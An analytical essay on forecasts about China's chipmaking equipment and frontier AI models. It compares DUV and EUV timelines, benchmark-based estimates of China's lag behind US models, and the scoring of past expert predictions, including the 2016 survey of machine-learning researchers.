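| EUV, product (early) | ASML's demonstration machine of 2008 to 5 nm production, 2020 | 12 years | Chinese EUV prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, product (late) | ASML's demonstration machine of 2006 to 5 nm production, 2020 | 14 years | Chinese EUV prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

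AI Futures Project takes the midpoint of each range as its median. For DUV, the industry method gives 2035 and the product method gives 2034 or 2035. For EUV, they give 2041 and 2038. The agreement on DUV is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods use the history of the same few machines and mostly end with the same event, TSMC's production in 2018.

The dates depend heavily on the choice of starting point. SMEE's first attempt at a DUV machine failed, and the Chinese government launched another lithography programme in 2008. Counting thirty years from 2008 instead of 2002 moves the earliest industry date for DUV from 2032 to 2038, which is already the latest date in the range. The EUV product dates rest on matching one secret prototype, known mainly from a Reuters report, to an ASML machine from almost twenty years earlier. Reuters reported that the prototype could produce EUV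 light but had not made working chips, and that its builders had used parts salvaged from older ASML machines. A Chinese team that depends on salvaged parts may be further behind than ASML was in 2006, because ASML could order the parts it needed.

A base rate drawn from a single success also leaves out the companies that failed. Canon and Nikon both worked on EUV, and neither brought a commercial machine to market. Omitting them makes it look as if any company would succeed given enough time. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post made a similar point, that with only one company as evidence, the upper bound might as well be "never".

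AI Futures Project lists several good reasons to expect China to be faster than ASML. Chinese engineers know which approach worked, so they can skip dead ends such as the liquid xenon that ASML tried before tin. They can hire ASML's former employees, and people in the EUV project told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without them. They can take apart imported DUV machines. The Chinese state is also paying, with $48 billion planned for the third phase of its main chip investment fund, whereas ASML's suppliers could not be sure EUV would ever make money. Part of ASML's thirty years may also reflect when the market wanted 7-nanometre chips, not how hard the machine was to build. ASML shipped a suitable model in 2015, three years before TSMC began producing such chips commercially.

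Most reasons to expect slower progress concern the steps after a prototype works. ASML improved its EUV machines over more than a decade with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which tested them on real wafers and invested in ASML. Chinese chipmakers have less experience and have preferred ASML's DUV machines whenever they could get them. SMEE built a prototype for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 and has still not sold it commercially. China's suppliers are also weak in areas where one missing part can stop the whole machine. For example, domestic firms provide less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings that even ordinary DUV machines require.

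The strongest arguments for a faster schedule concern building a machine, while those for a slower one concern making money with it. The dates in the table are therefore more believable for commercial use than for a first working machine. AI Futures Project presents the dates as a starting point to adjust and doesn't attach probabilities to them, so the forecast can't be given a Brier score, though it will have missed by at least a year if China reaches the DUV milestone in 2031.

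### What specialists and industry figures have said

In 2021, CSET asked seven semiconductor specialists when China would have an internationally competitive photolithography industry. AI Futures Project criticises the question as vague. A firm might be competitive in cheap DUV machines but not in EUV, so even a precise year would be hard to check. The survey is more useful for its finding that respondents considered skilled people China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined. The later accounts of former ASML employees in the EUV project fit that judgment, but they don't show whether any forecast date was right.

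Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying in 2024 that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. This could mean that China would begin commercial 5-nanometre production with EUV 10 to 15 years after TSMC, which began in 2020. That gives a range of 2030 to 2035. It could also mean that China needed another 10 to 15 years from the time he spoke, which gives 2034 to 2039. The later range overlaps with the base-rate forecast for EUV, and the earlier one ends before that forecast begins.

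In March 2026, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines. The bank UBS was more cautious in September. It expected that China could produce immersion DUV machines in high volume between 2028 and 2031 but was unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

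Chinese official targets have been more optimistic. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists goals from the technical roadmap for "Made in China 2025", including domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030. If The Information's report that manufacturing began only in 2026 is right, China missed the DUV target by at least a year and a half. Targets are meant to push people, so it would be unfair to judge this one as a forecast, but an analyst who had used it as one would have been wrong. In March 2026, leading Chinese chip executives still described combining the light source, optics and wafer stage into a complete EUV system as a problem to solve by 2030, according to The Business Times' *China’s top chip bosses urge supportive policies to create ‘China’s ASML’*.

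Rumours have been no more reliable. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese media claimed in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production of EUV machines that year and mass production in 2026. No primary source has confirmed this.

A forecaster who answered "not yet" to every one of these claims would have a very good record so far, which is a reason to be wary of announcements. But if China does succeed, the same forecaster will miss it, and that is the event the minister wanted a forecast for.

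### How the wording changes the date

Some of these forecasts are about different stages of the same process, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. From 2006 to 2019, ASML had EUV machines that could reasonably be called "pre-commercial". If Patel's prediction covers anything in that range, China's 2025 prototype may already satisfy it, and he could be right about 2030 while the commercial machine is still ten years away.

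ASML's own dates show how much the choice of word matters. The table below uses AI Futures Project's assumption that China's 2025 prototype matches the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. AI Futures Project calculated only the last row, and the other rows apply the same arithmetic to dates from its post.

| What counts as "having EUV" | ASML's date | Equivalent date for China |
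|---|---|---|
| A demonstration machine | 2006–2008 | 2025 |
| A full prototype | 2010 | 2027–2029 |
| Shipping a machine for high-volume production | 2017 | 2034–2036 |
| Commercial production of 7 nm chips | 2019 | 2036–2038 |
| Commercial production of 5 nm chips | 2020 | 2037–2039 |

Changing the definition alone moves the answer by 12 to 14 years, more than the whole range of the base-rate forecast for EUV. RAND's EUV question sets a threshold of 90 wafers an hour, so it probably belongs in the middle row. If so, the crowd's 45% chance of a machine before 2030 looks much too high, though it would be more reasonable if forecasters were thinking of a working prototype. AI Futures Project makes a related complaint about a Metaculus question on the first "fully functional" Chinese EUV machine, because one prototype might qualify many years before any factory depended on it.

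Even small differences in wording matter. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative announced its EUV question, it wrote "produce or sell", but the question itself used only "produce". Someone who read the announcement might have wondered whether a Chinese dealer in second-hand ASML machines would count. Readers had to check the detailed criteria to learn that it would not.

"Mass production" is just as vague. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, the July report said that Chinese manufacturers planned to ship about five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Five machines are about 6% of what China imported in a year, and 20 are less than a quarter. Shipment numbers also don't measure what the machines can do. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that SMIC was testing a DUV machine from Yuliangsheng for 28-nanometre chips, with mass production possible from 2027.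 AI Futures Project compares such a machine to an ASML model from 2009, six years before the first ASML model suited to 7-nanometre chips. Yuliangsheng could therefore meet its 2027 target without disproving a forecast of 7-nanometre production in the mid-2030s.

In two further cases, a forecaster who took the word "commercial" or "tool" literally might have ruled that a milestone had passed. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* examines a machine that the Hangzhou city government announced as China's first commercial electron-beam lithography machine. Chinese media presented it as a way around ASML, though it was only entering application testing at the time. In *The Chip Insider*, an analyst at the chip research company TechInsights dismisses a reported Chinese "EUV tool" as "little more than a lightbulb". He says China had developed only the light source, which was 20 times less powerful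 than 15-year-old Western technology.

In future, asking about wafers would be safer than asking about machines. For example, forecasters could give the probability that a named chipmaker will sell at least a stated number of 7-nanometre wafers in 2032, with Chinese machines printing every critical layer. This question would be much closer to the minister's real concern, though there would be some argument about the answer. Independent analysts can sometimes identify how a manufacturer made a chip by taking it apart, but they would find it harder to prove which company's machine had printed it.

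### Forecasts of chip output

China's output of AI chips depends partly on imported machines, so forecasts often depend on the political decision of whether to keep allowing those exports. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new Washington think tank, has published projections for both cases. If China keeps importing DUV machines at the present rate, it could approach or even reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade, according to ChinaTalk's interview with the think tank's co-founder Nick Brown. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* reports the think tank's projection that if exports stop now, China could be making roughly one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s.

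The very large difference between these projections depends on the assumption that Chinese firms cannot soon replace the missing imports, which is the same question as in the lithography forecast. A ban would matter much less than the projection implies if domestic manufacturers deliver 20 usable machines in 2027 and then expand quickly, but it could matter about as much as the think tank expects if their machines remain stuck at 28 nanometres. The think tank's staff also argue for the ban, which is a good reason to want an independent model, though not to dismiss theirs.

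The forecast is conditional, which limits what anyone can learn from the result. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would end sales of immersion machines to the main Chinese chipmakers and ban servicing of the machines they already have. If it passes, nobody will observe what China would have produced with continued imports, and if it fails, the forecast of a hundredfold gap can't be tested.

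Forecasts for particular companies are even harder to check. The earlier crowd forecast for SMIC was about the share of its revenue from more advanced chips, which can rise because SMIC makes more of them, because their price goes up, or because older chips sell badly. For Huawei, which designs AI chips and lost access to TSMC's factories in 2020, Metaculus forecasters have predicted what its likely customers will do. They give a 99% probability that a Chinese firm will place a large order for domestic AI chips before 2027, and a 71% probability that, if a Chinese firm trains a frontier model by then, a Chinese frontier model will have been trained mainly on Chinese chips. A large order would show that buyers want the chips, but not how many Huawei and SMIC can deliver.

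## Forecasts of China's frontier AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Forecasts of when China will have the best one usually start from China's lag, the number of months by which its models trail American ones. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two lags that people often confuse. The backward-looking lag, which analysts can measure from published results, is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. The forward-looking lag, which analysts have to forecast, is the time Chinese developers will take to reach today's best American score.

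The two can differ greatly, even on the same index. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model at the time. scaling01 estimates that American models had passed K3's overall score about five months earlier. But on the same index, the Chinese trend line doesn't reach the level of Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, until March 2027, eleven months after its launch in April 2026.

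### How the yardstick changes the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has led this index since 2023 is American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The best Chinese model at that point, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8. These scores are uncertain, and Epoch's interval for Qwen3-Max, about 140 to 153, includes GPT-5.2's score, one of the highest among American models in December 2025.

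scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 on Epoch's scale, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The 90% interval around the score is 4.3 points wide. OpenAI's models gain about 14 points a year and Anthropic's about 25, so the interval equals roughly two to almost four months of progress.

The same blogger found a lag of only about 1.5 months for Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of that index, and Kimi K3 is especially good at programming. Epoch's index weights benchmarks by statistical fit and includes hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 did worse than an American model from seven months earlier.

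The longest recent estimate comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with this probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

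A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which every 200-point increase triples the odds of success. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months. The difference comes from the choice of tests. The two models scored 90% and 96% on a public set of science questions, and 97% and 100% on one mathematics test, which left little room for a gap. They scored 44% and 78% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, which reduces the concern that a US agency might favor tests that show an American lead.

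The gap is smallest in users' votes on Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes from such rankings that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464, a difference of 2.7% (The Next Web, 2026).

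The 2.7% figure means very little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing the ranking or any of its predictions. On the usual scale for such ratings, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, a 39-point lead means that users have a small but real preference for the American answer, choosing it about 56% of the time. The Next Web contrasts the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those were differences in benchmark scores, which measure something else.

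The gap is much larger on tests of hacking ability. CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model was announced. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% on a test that uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have seen all of this lead.

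The newest general figures, from October 2026, are in PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an annual industry report. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the best Chinese model with publicly available weights, scores 46 points on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58.

| Yardstick | Date | Chinese model | Distance from the best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
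| Epoch index, average | 2023–2025 | Best at each time | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Arena votes | March 2026 | ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview | 39 points, or 44% of votes against 56% |
| CAISI's benchmarks | Published May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch index, unofficial estimate | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Intelligence Index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | About 1.5 months |
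| Browser hacking test | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 32.2% against 76.2% |
| Intelligence Index | October 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 points against 58 |

A 2026 forecast that China will be "within three months" is therefore already right on one index and wrong on another. A forecasting question must specify which index it uses, and for most policy purposes a broad index that includes some private tests is better than one based on users' votes.

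### Open models and Chinese models

News reports often confuse China's lag behind the US with the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private. The two comparisons overlap because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed. But Qwen3-Max, the best Chinese model on Epoch's index at the end of 2025, was available only through Alibaba's service, and OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b.

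In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This figure and the seven-month Chinese lag cover different models and years, so the difference between them does not show that China has gained three months. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi expected Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to be the best open model. If the best open model is Chinese, the Chinese lag cannot be longer than the open lag measured in the same way. The Chinese lag on this index has therefore probably fallen below its earlier average, though by less than three months if scaling01's estimate is right.

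AISI's figures have caused the same confusion. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on hacking tasks, two recent open models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents this as a finding about China. Both open models are Chinese, but AISI tested only hacking, and it compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. On general ability, AISI had earlier cited outside data that put open models four to eight months behind.

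### Questions with an outcome

Few forecasts about Chinese models have both a probability and a clear outcome. In May 2023 two Metaculus users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), asked whether there would be a "frontier AI lab" in China before 2026. The forecast from 136 people was 83%, and the question resolved as "yes" on 28 May 2024. That gives a Brier score of 0.03, which is very good. But Metaculus doesn't give a date for the 83% in its summary, and a forecast made in 2023 would deserve more credit than one made the week before the outcome.

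A laboratory could evidently count as "frontier" without being in the lead, since no Chinese model has led Epoch's index in any year since 2023. In a related Metaculus question, the median forecast was between five and six frontier laboratories worldwide at the end of 2025. A Chinese company could join a group of that size much more easily than it could take first place.

In March 2023, four days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Metaculus user Lawrence (2023) posted the question *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance*. The benchmark was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of academic subjects. "Few-shot" means the model sees a few solved examples before each question. The 64 forecasters' median answer was 26 May 2025, but Metaculus annulled the question on 7 September 2025, so nobody received a score.

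The question's wording may explain why it was annulled. A developer can test a model on the same exam without giving it examples, or let it reason at length before answering, and either choice changes the score. If Chinese developers published only results from other methods, a strict judge could not count them, but also could not conclude that the event had not happened. The condition made the question more precise in 2023, but also made it depend on a testing method that developers could stop using.

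Epoch's index offers a rough substitute for the missing ruling. It gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, a score of 139.3. By that measure, a Chinese model had passed GPT-4 at least four months before the crowd's median date. This suggests that the crowd expected China to progress more slowly than it did, but the comparison cannot replace scoring the forecasts on the actual question.

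In the other scored forecast, the crowd on RAND's platform missed on Chatbot Arena's top three, with a Brier score of 0.49. The average score for that question and the one on frontier laboratories is 0.26, about the score from always saying 50%. Two questions answered by two different crowds are not enough to show whether people forecast Chinese models better than chance, and one more question could move the average a lot in either direction.

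Metaculus' *AI in China* collects 45 questions of this kind, about Chinese laboratories, the training of large models and Chinese AI policy. Some have attracted very few forecasters. For example, only eight people had forecast when a Chinese organisation would train a large model on a certain class of very fast chips, and in September 2025 their median date was 14 February 2025, seven months in the past. Some of those forecasts may have been long out of date, and eight are too few to be called a crowd forecast.

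### The prediction that a Chinese laboratory would take first place

The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes each October, makes about ten predictions a year and grades them the next year. In 2025 it predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard", and gave LMArena (also called Arena) and Artificial Analysis as examples. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* grades this as a hit, citing only Kimi K3's rise to first place on Arena's WebDev board in July 2026.

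That board ranks models by how well they build web pages. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* reports that judges there preferred Kimi K3's work about 76% of the time, compared with 58% for the best American models. However, Kimi K3 came ninth on Arena's general text leaderboard.

Before the grading, the report's own website had set a stricter test. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* required first place for broad ability and a lead that would survive routine updates of the leaderboard, and said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". The prediction failed this test. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) shows Anthropic leading the Intelligence Index and Google leading Arena in October 2026.

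The grade depends on which wording of the prediction is used. A newsletter from Benaich's firm, Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), had shortened it to "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard", which Kimi K3 clearly satisfied. The full sentence is ambiguous, because "major leaderboard" might include a leaderboard for a single task. Even according to the verdict, this was not overall or lasting supremacy. The report also uses the grade "partial", which would have fitted better.

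When the prediction was made, a short spell in first place on some leaderboard was already likely, because DeepSeek-R1 had briefly matched the top American model on Arena eight months earlier, in February 2025. The prediction also came without a probability. By the report's own count, 33 of the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018 were hits (48%). Without probabilities, readers can't tell whether that is a good record, because it depends on how safe the predictions were.

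The 2024 edition had made a related prediction, without naming China, that an open-source alternative would surpass OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 did so within about three months, scoring 79.8% against o1's 79.2% on a mathematics competition, 97.3% against 96.4% on a second mathematics set, and 49.2% against 48.9% on a set of 500 programming tasks, a difference of one or two tasks. The prediction came true as worded, but these results could not show which model was generally better.

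### What specialists have said

In January 2026, a year after DeepSeek-R1, leading figures in Chinese AI gave their own forecasts at a summit in Beijing. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports three of them:

| Specialist | Forecast | When it can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Justin Lin, head of Alibaba's Qwen models | Less than a 20% chance that a Chinese company surpasses OpenAI or Anthropic in three to five years | January 2029 to January 2031 |
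| Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent and formerly at OpenAI | Three to five years is a realistic time for China to catch up | January 2029 to January 2031 |
| Tang Jie, of Zhipu AI | The gap with the United States may be widening | No date or number |

All three run or advise the teams that would have to do the overtaking, so they know far more than outsiders about Chinese training runs and chip supplies. They may also have reasons to sound cautious. Executives at the summit blamed limited computing capacity and US export controls, and a company that wants more chips has little reason to say it can win without them.

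Lin's forecast is the most useful because it includes a number, but he didn't specify how to judge whether it came true. Someone using the WebDev leaderboard could claim that a Chinese company surpassed both American firms six months after he spoke, while someone using Epoch's index would find that none had come close.

Lin was pessimistic compared with a crude baseline, the rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from its past frequency when nothing else is known. After m years without the event, the probability of another n years without it is (m + 1) ÷ (m + n + 1). No Chinese model led Epoch's index in the three years from 2023 to 2025, so the rule gives a 43% chance of a Chinese lead within three further years and 56% within five. Lin's figure is less than half as high. The rule doesn't account for the causes of the American lead, which Lin evidently thought would last.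 According to the discussion at the summit, American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than China's.

Yao and Lin don't necessarily disagree, since a company can catch up with a rival without surpassing it. But Yao named the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main obstacle, and the base-rate forecast puts Chinese EUV production in 2037 at the earliest. If that forecast is right, Chinese developers would have to catch up some other way to meet his timetable.

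Within months, Tang's statement was true on one measure and false on another. scaling01 finds that Anthropic gains 25 points a year on Epoch's scale, while Zhipu, the fastest-improving Chinese developer, gains about 16, so the gap is widening. On the Intelligence Index, however, the trend lines converge, and open models' lag in hacking has shrunk.

About a week before Kimi K3's release in July 2026, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Kimi K3 trailed the best American models on most broad measures, so the firm could still argue that it had not "truly" reached the frontier, although some observers treated the model as a refutation. The firm's founder, Dylan Patel, said afterwards that a talented small team had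 made up for much of the shortage of chips. That is a sensible revision, but the original claim included no date or score by which to judge it.

Others, by contrast, said that China was catching up quickly. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who said that Kimi K3 could narrow the gap "within 'weeks'". One technology executive told NDTV that the gap for open models had fallen from ten months to four and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". He extrapolated from two data points and gave no date. More careful observers gave estimates of the lag close to the broad index. OpenAI's Dean Ball compared Kimi K3 on programming tasks to the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which implies a lag of at least three and a half months. The blogger thezvi estimated the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

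Two simple rules did about as well as these judges. A forecaster who predicted at the end of 2025 that Epoch's average of seven months would still hold in mid-2026 would have missed CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro by one month and scaling01's for Kimi K3 by about two. Extending the Chinese trend line would have been more accurate, because Kimi K3's preliminary score was exactly on it, as thezvi points out. The model still surprised people who had reasoned from chip shortages and impressed people who looked at coding tests.

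In the same article, scaling01 also published dated forecasts that will test such rules. On Epoch's index, the Chinese trend reaches Mythos Preview's level on 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to June 2027, and never overtakes the American trend. On the Intelligence Index, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot alone passes Anthropic in February 2027. scaling01 trusts Epoch's index but not the Intelligence Index. If both sets of forecasts come true, the argument over which country is ahead will continue, because each country will lead on one of the indices.

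### Testing the explanations for error

In their clearest misses, on Chatbot Arena and probably on the annulled question, forecasters underestimated Chinese models. One explanation is that Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, as Patel notes, so a forecaster who counts only the chips inside China will expect weaker models. This probably matters, but Epoch's data suggest that forecasters also overestimated how much computing power a given level of ability would require. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth as much computation in training as GPT-4, yet its March 2025 version scored almost 11 points higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, came within 2.4 points of xAI's Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the estimated computation, though the figure for Grok 4 is speculative.

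Other inputs can lead people to overestimate China's prospects. Some conclude that China will soon win the AI race because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and trains large numbers of engineers. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, replies that electricity is little use without advanced chips, and that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian argues that such claims persist even though Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations.

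Developers can also make up for missing chips through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says it has traced such attempts to Chinese laboratories. It is unclear how much they contributed to Kimi K3. The AI researcher Michiel Bakker called its results "impossible to explain through distillation alone", and thezvi thinks distillation clearly contributed but is far from the full explanation. As evidence of distillation, scaling01 points out that Chinese scores on the Intelligence Index began rising faster than American ones between August and October 2025, but admits that ordinary catching up, training aimed at visible tests, or luck could produce the same pattern.

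If distillation does matter, one would expect a short and fairly steady lag. A developer that learns from the leader's outputs can follow closely, but those outputs help it less as it catches up and not at all once it is ahead. It would therefore be a mistake to forecast that the follower will overtake the leader just because the gap has been narrowing.

Unreleased models make the lag look shorter than it is. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, although scaling01 says it may not have been the version that launched. Counting from that date would lengthen the forward-looking lag from eleven months to more than twelve. Chinese labs may also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American companies test more thoroughly before release, which could add a month to the true gap.

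Policy can change the measured lag even if Chinese ability does not change. The blogger suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models in mid-2026 because it was unclear whether they could legally release them. If so, part of Kimi K3's apparent progress was due to American delay. Forecasting the gap between publicly released models in 2028 therefore requires predicting what the US government will let American companies release and how many chips it will let China buy, and knowledge of machine learning helps little with either.

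Selective benchmarks have the best-documented effect. CAISI's comparison puts DeepSeek V4 Pro two months behind on the tests its developer chose and eight months behind on CAISI's own tests, a six-month difference due to the choice of tests. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5, on 12. The list included no hacking tests, no tests with very long documents and little serious mathematics. Forecasters who update on a developer's announcement will therefore tend to change their forecasts too much, and would do better to wait a few weeks for independent results.

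### Specialists and generalists on the same questions

None of these forecasts comes from a study that scored China specialists and generalists on the same questions about Chinese models. Metaculus and the RAND platform published crowd forecasts without a separate score for people who know Chinese AI. No generalists answered alongside the executives in Beijing, whose forecasts have not yet resolved. RAND did compare policy specialists with a crowd, but on lithography, and only one deadline has passed.

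Metaculus' 45 questions would be a natural starting point for such a study, but they would provide less evidence than 45 independent questions, because a single strong release can settle several questions about leaderboards and benchmarks on the same day. If specialists had correctly expected DeepSeek-R1, they might have answered five questions correctly through one good judgment, and a fair analysis would have to count those five answers as little more than one.

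## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, checked against events

Too few forecasts about Chinese AI have been scored to show whether specialists can foresee progress. A survey about AI in general provides a larger test, since researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) answered.

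### The respondents and their answers

The invitation didn't mention the topic, to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of people with strong views about the future of AI. Respondents had fewer citations on average than those who didn't reply (about 2,700 against 4,500) and had spent fewer years in the field. These differences probably had little effect on the forecasts for human-level AI, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected it.

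Forecasts differed by where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. For China and the United States alone, the figures were 28 and 76 years. Both groups had published at the same conferences, so a difference in technical knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The survey's overall figure of 45 years therefore depends partly on how many people from each region replied.

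The 32 milestones ranged from folding laundry and winning at poker to writing a bestseller and proving publishable theorems. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Each milestone went to a random subset of 24 to 52 respondents.

Some respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Answers to the two forms should have been consistent, but often weren't. For a song good enough for the American Top 40, respondents who named years gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance, while those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at a median of 27.5%. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear evidence on which form is more accurate, so they fitted a smooth curve to each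 person's three answers and averaged the curves from both forms.

They also knew of Tetlock's finding that simple extrapolation beat political experts, and they accepted that scientific breakthroughs might be even harder to predict than politics. But they argued that long-term progress in computer hardware, solar energy and genomics has been remarkably regular, even though individual breakthroughs are not. Performance in computer vision and game playing had followed similar trends, which AI experts could use in their forecasts. Averaging many answers should help too. This argument is good for milestones that extend a measured trend, such as accuracy in transcribing speech, but much weaker for writing a bestselling novel, where there is no such trend to extend.

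### From dates to a score

In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, an analyst scored all 32 milestones using the median answers of the respondents who had named years. Because "feasible" allowed a laboratory a year to do the work, the analyst counted anything publicly achieved by February 2023 as feasible a year earlier, five and a half years after the survey. The analyst gave each milestone the highest of the three probabilities whose date had passed by that earlier point, or 10% if none had.

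One milestone was to write clear, efficient Python code for simple algorithms, such as one that sorts a list. The median forecasts were a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 10 years and 90% within 20 years. After five and a half years, only the 3-year mark had passed, so the forecast counted as 10%. The analyst ruled that AI had achieved the milestone, which gives a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

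| Milestone | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Probability used | Achieved by February 2023? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Beat the best players at the computer game Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2, 5.5, 10 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 3, 5, 10 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
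| Write simple Python code | 3, 10, 20 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| Transcribe speech in a noisy place | 5, 10, 20 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2, 7, 15 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 15, 35, 55 | 10% | No | 0.01 |

Under this rule, 24 milestones counted as 10% forecasts, and six of them happened. Seven counted as 50%, and three happened. Only the poker milestone counted as 90%, and it happened. The squared errors add up to 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 0.01 = 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives the published score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every milestone.

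The six surprises account for more than 70% of the total error. The calibration figures are too few to prove much. Three successes out of seven are consistent with a true rate of 50%, but also with almost any rate between 10% and 80%.

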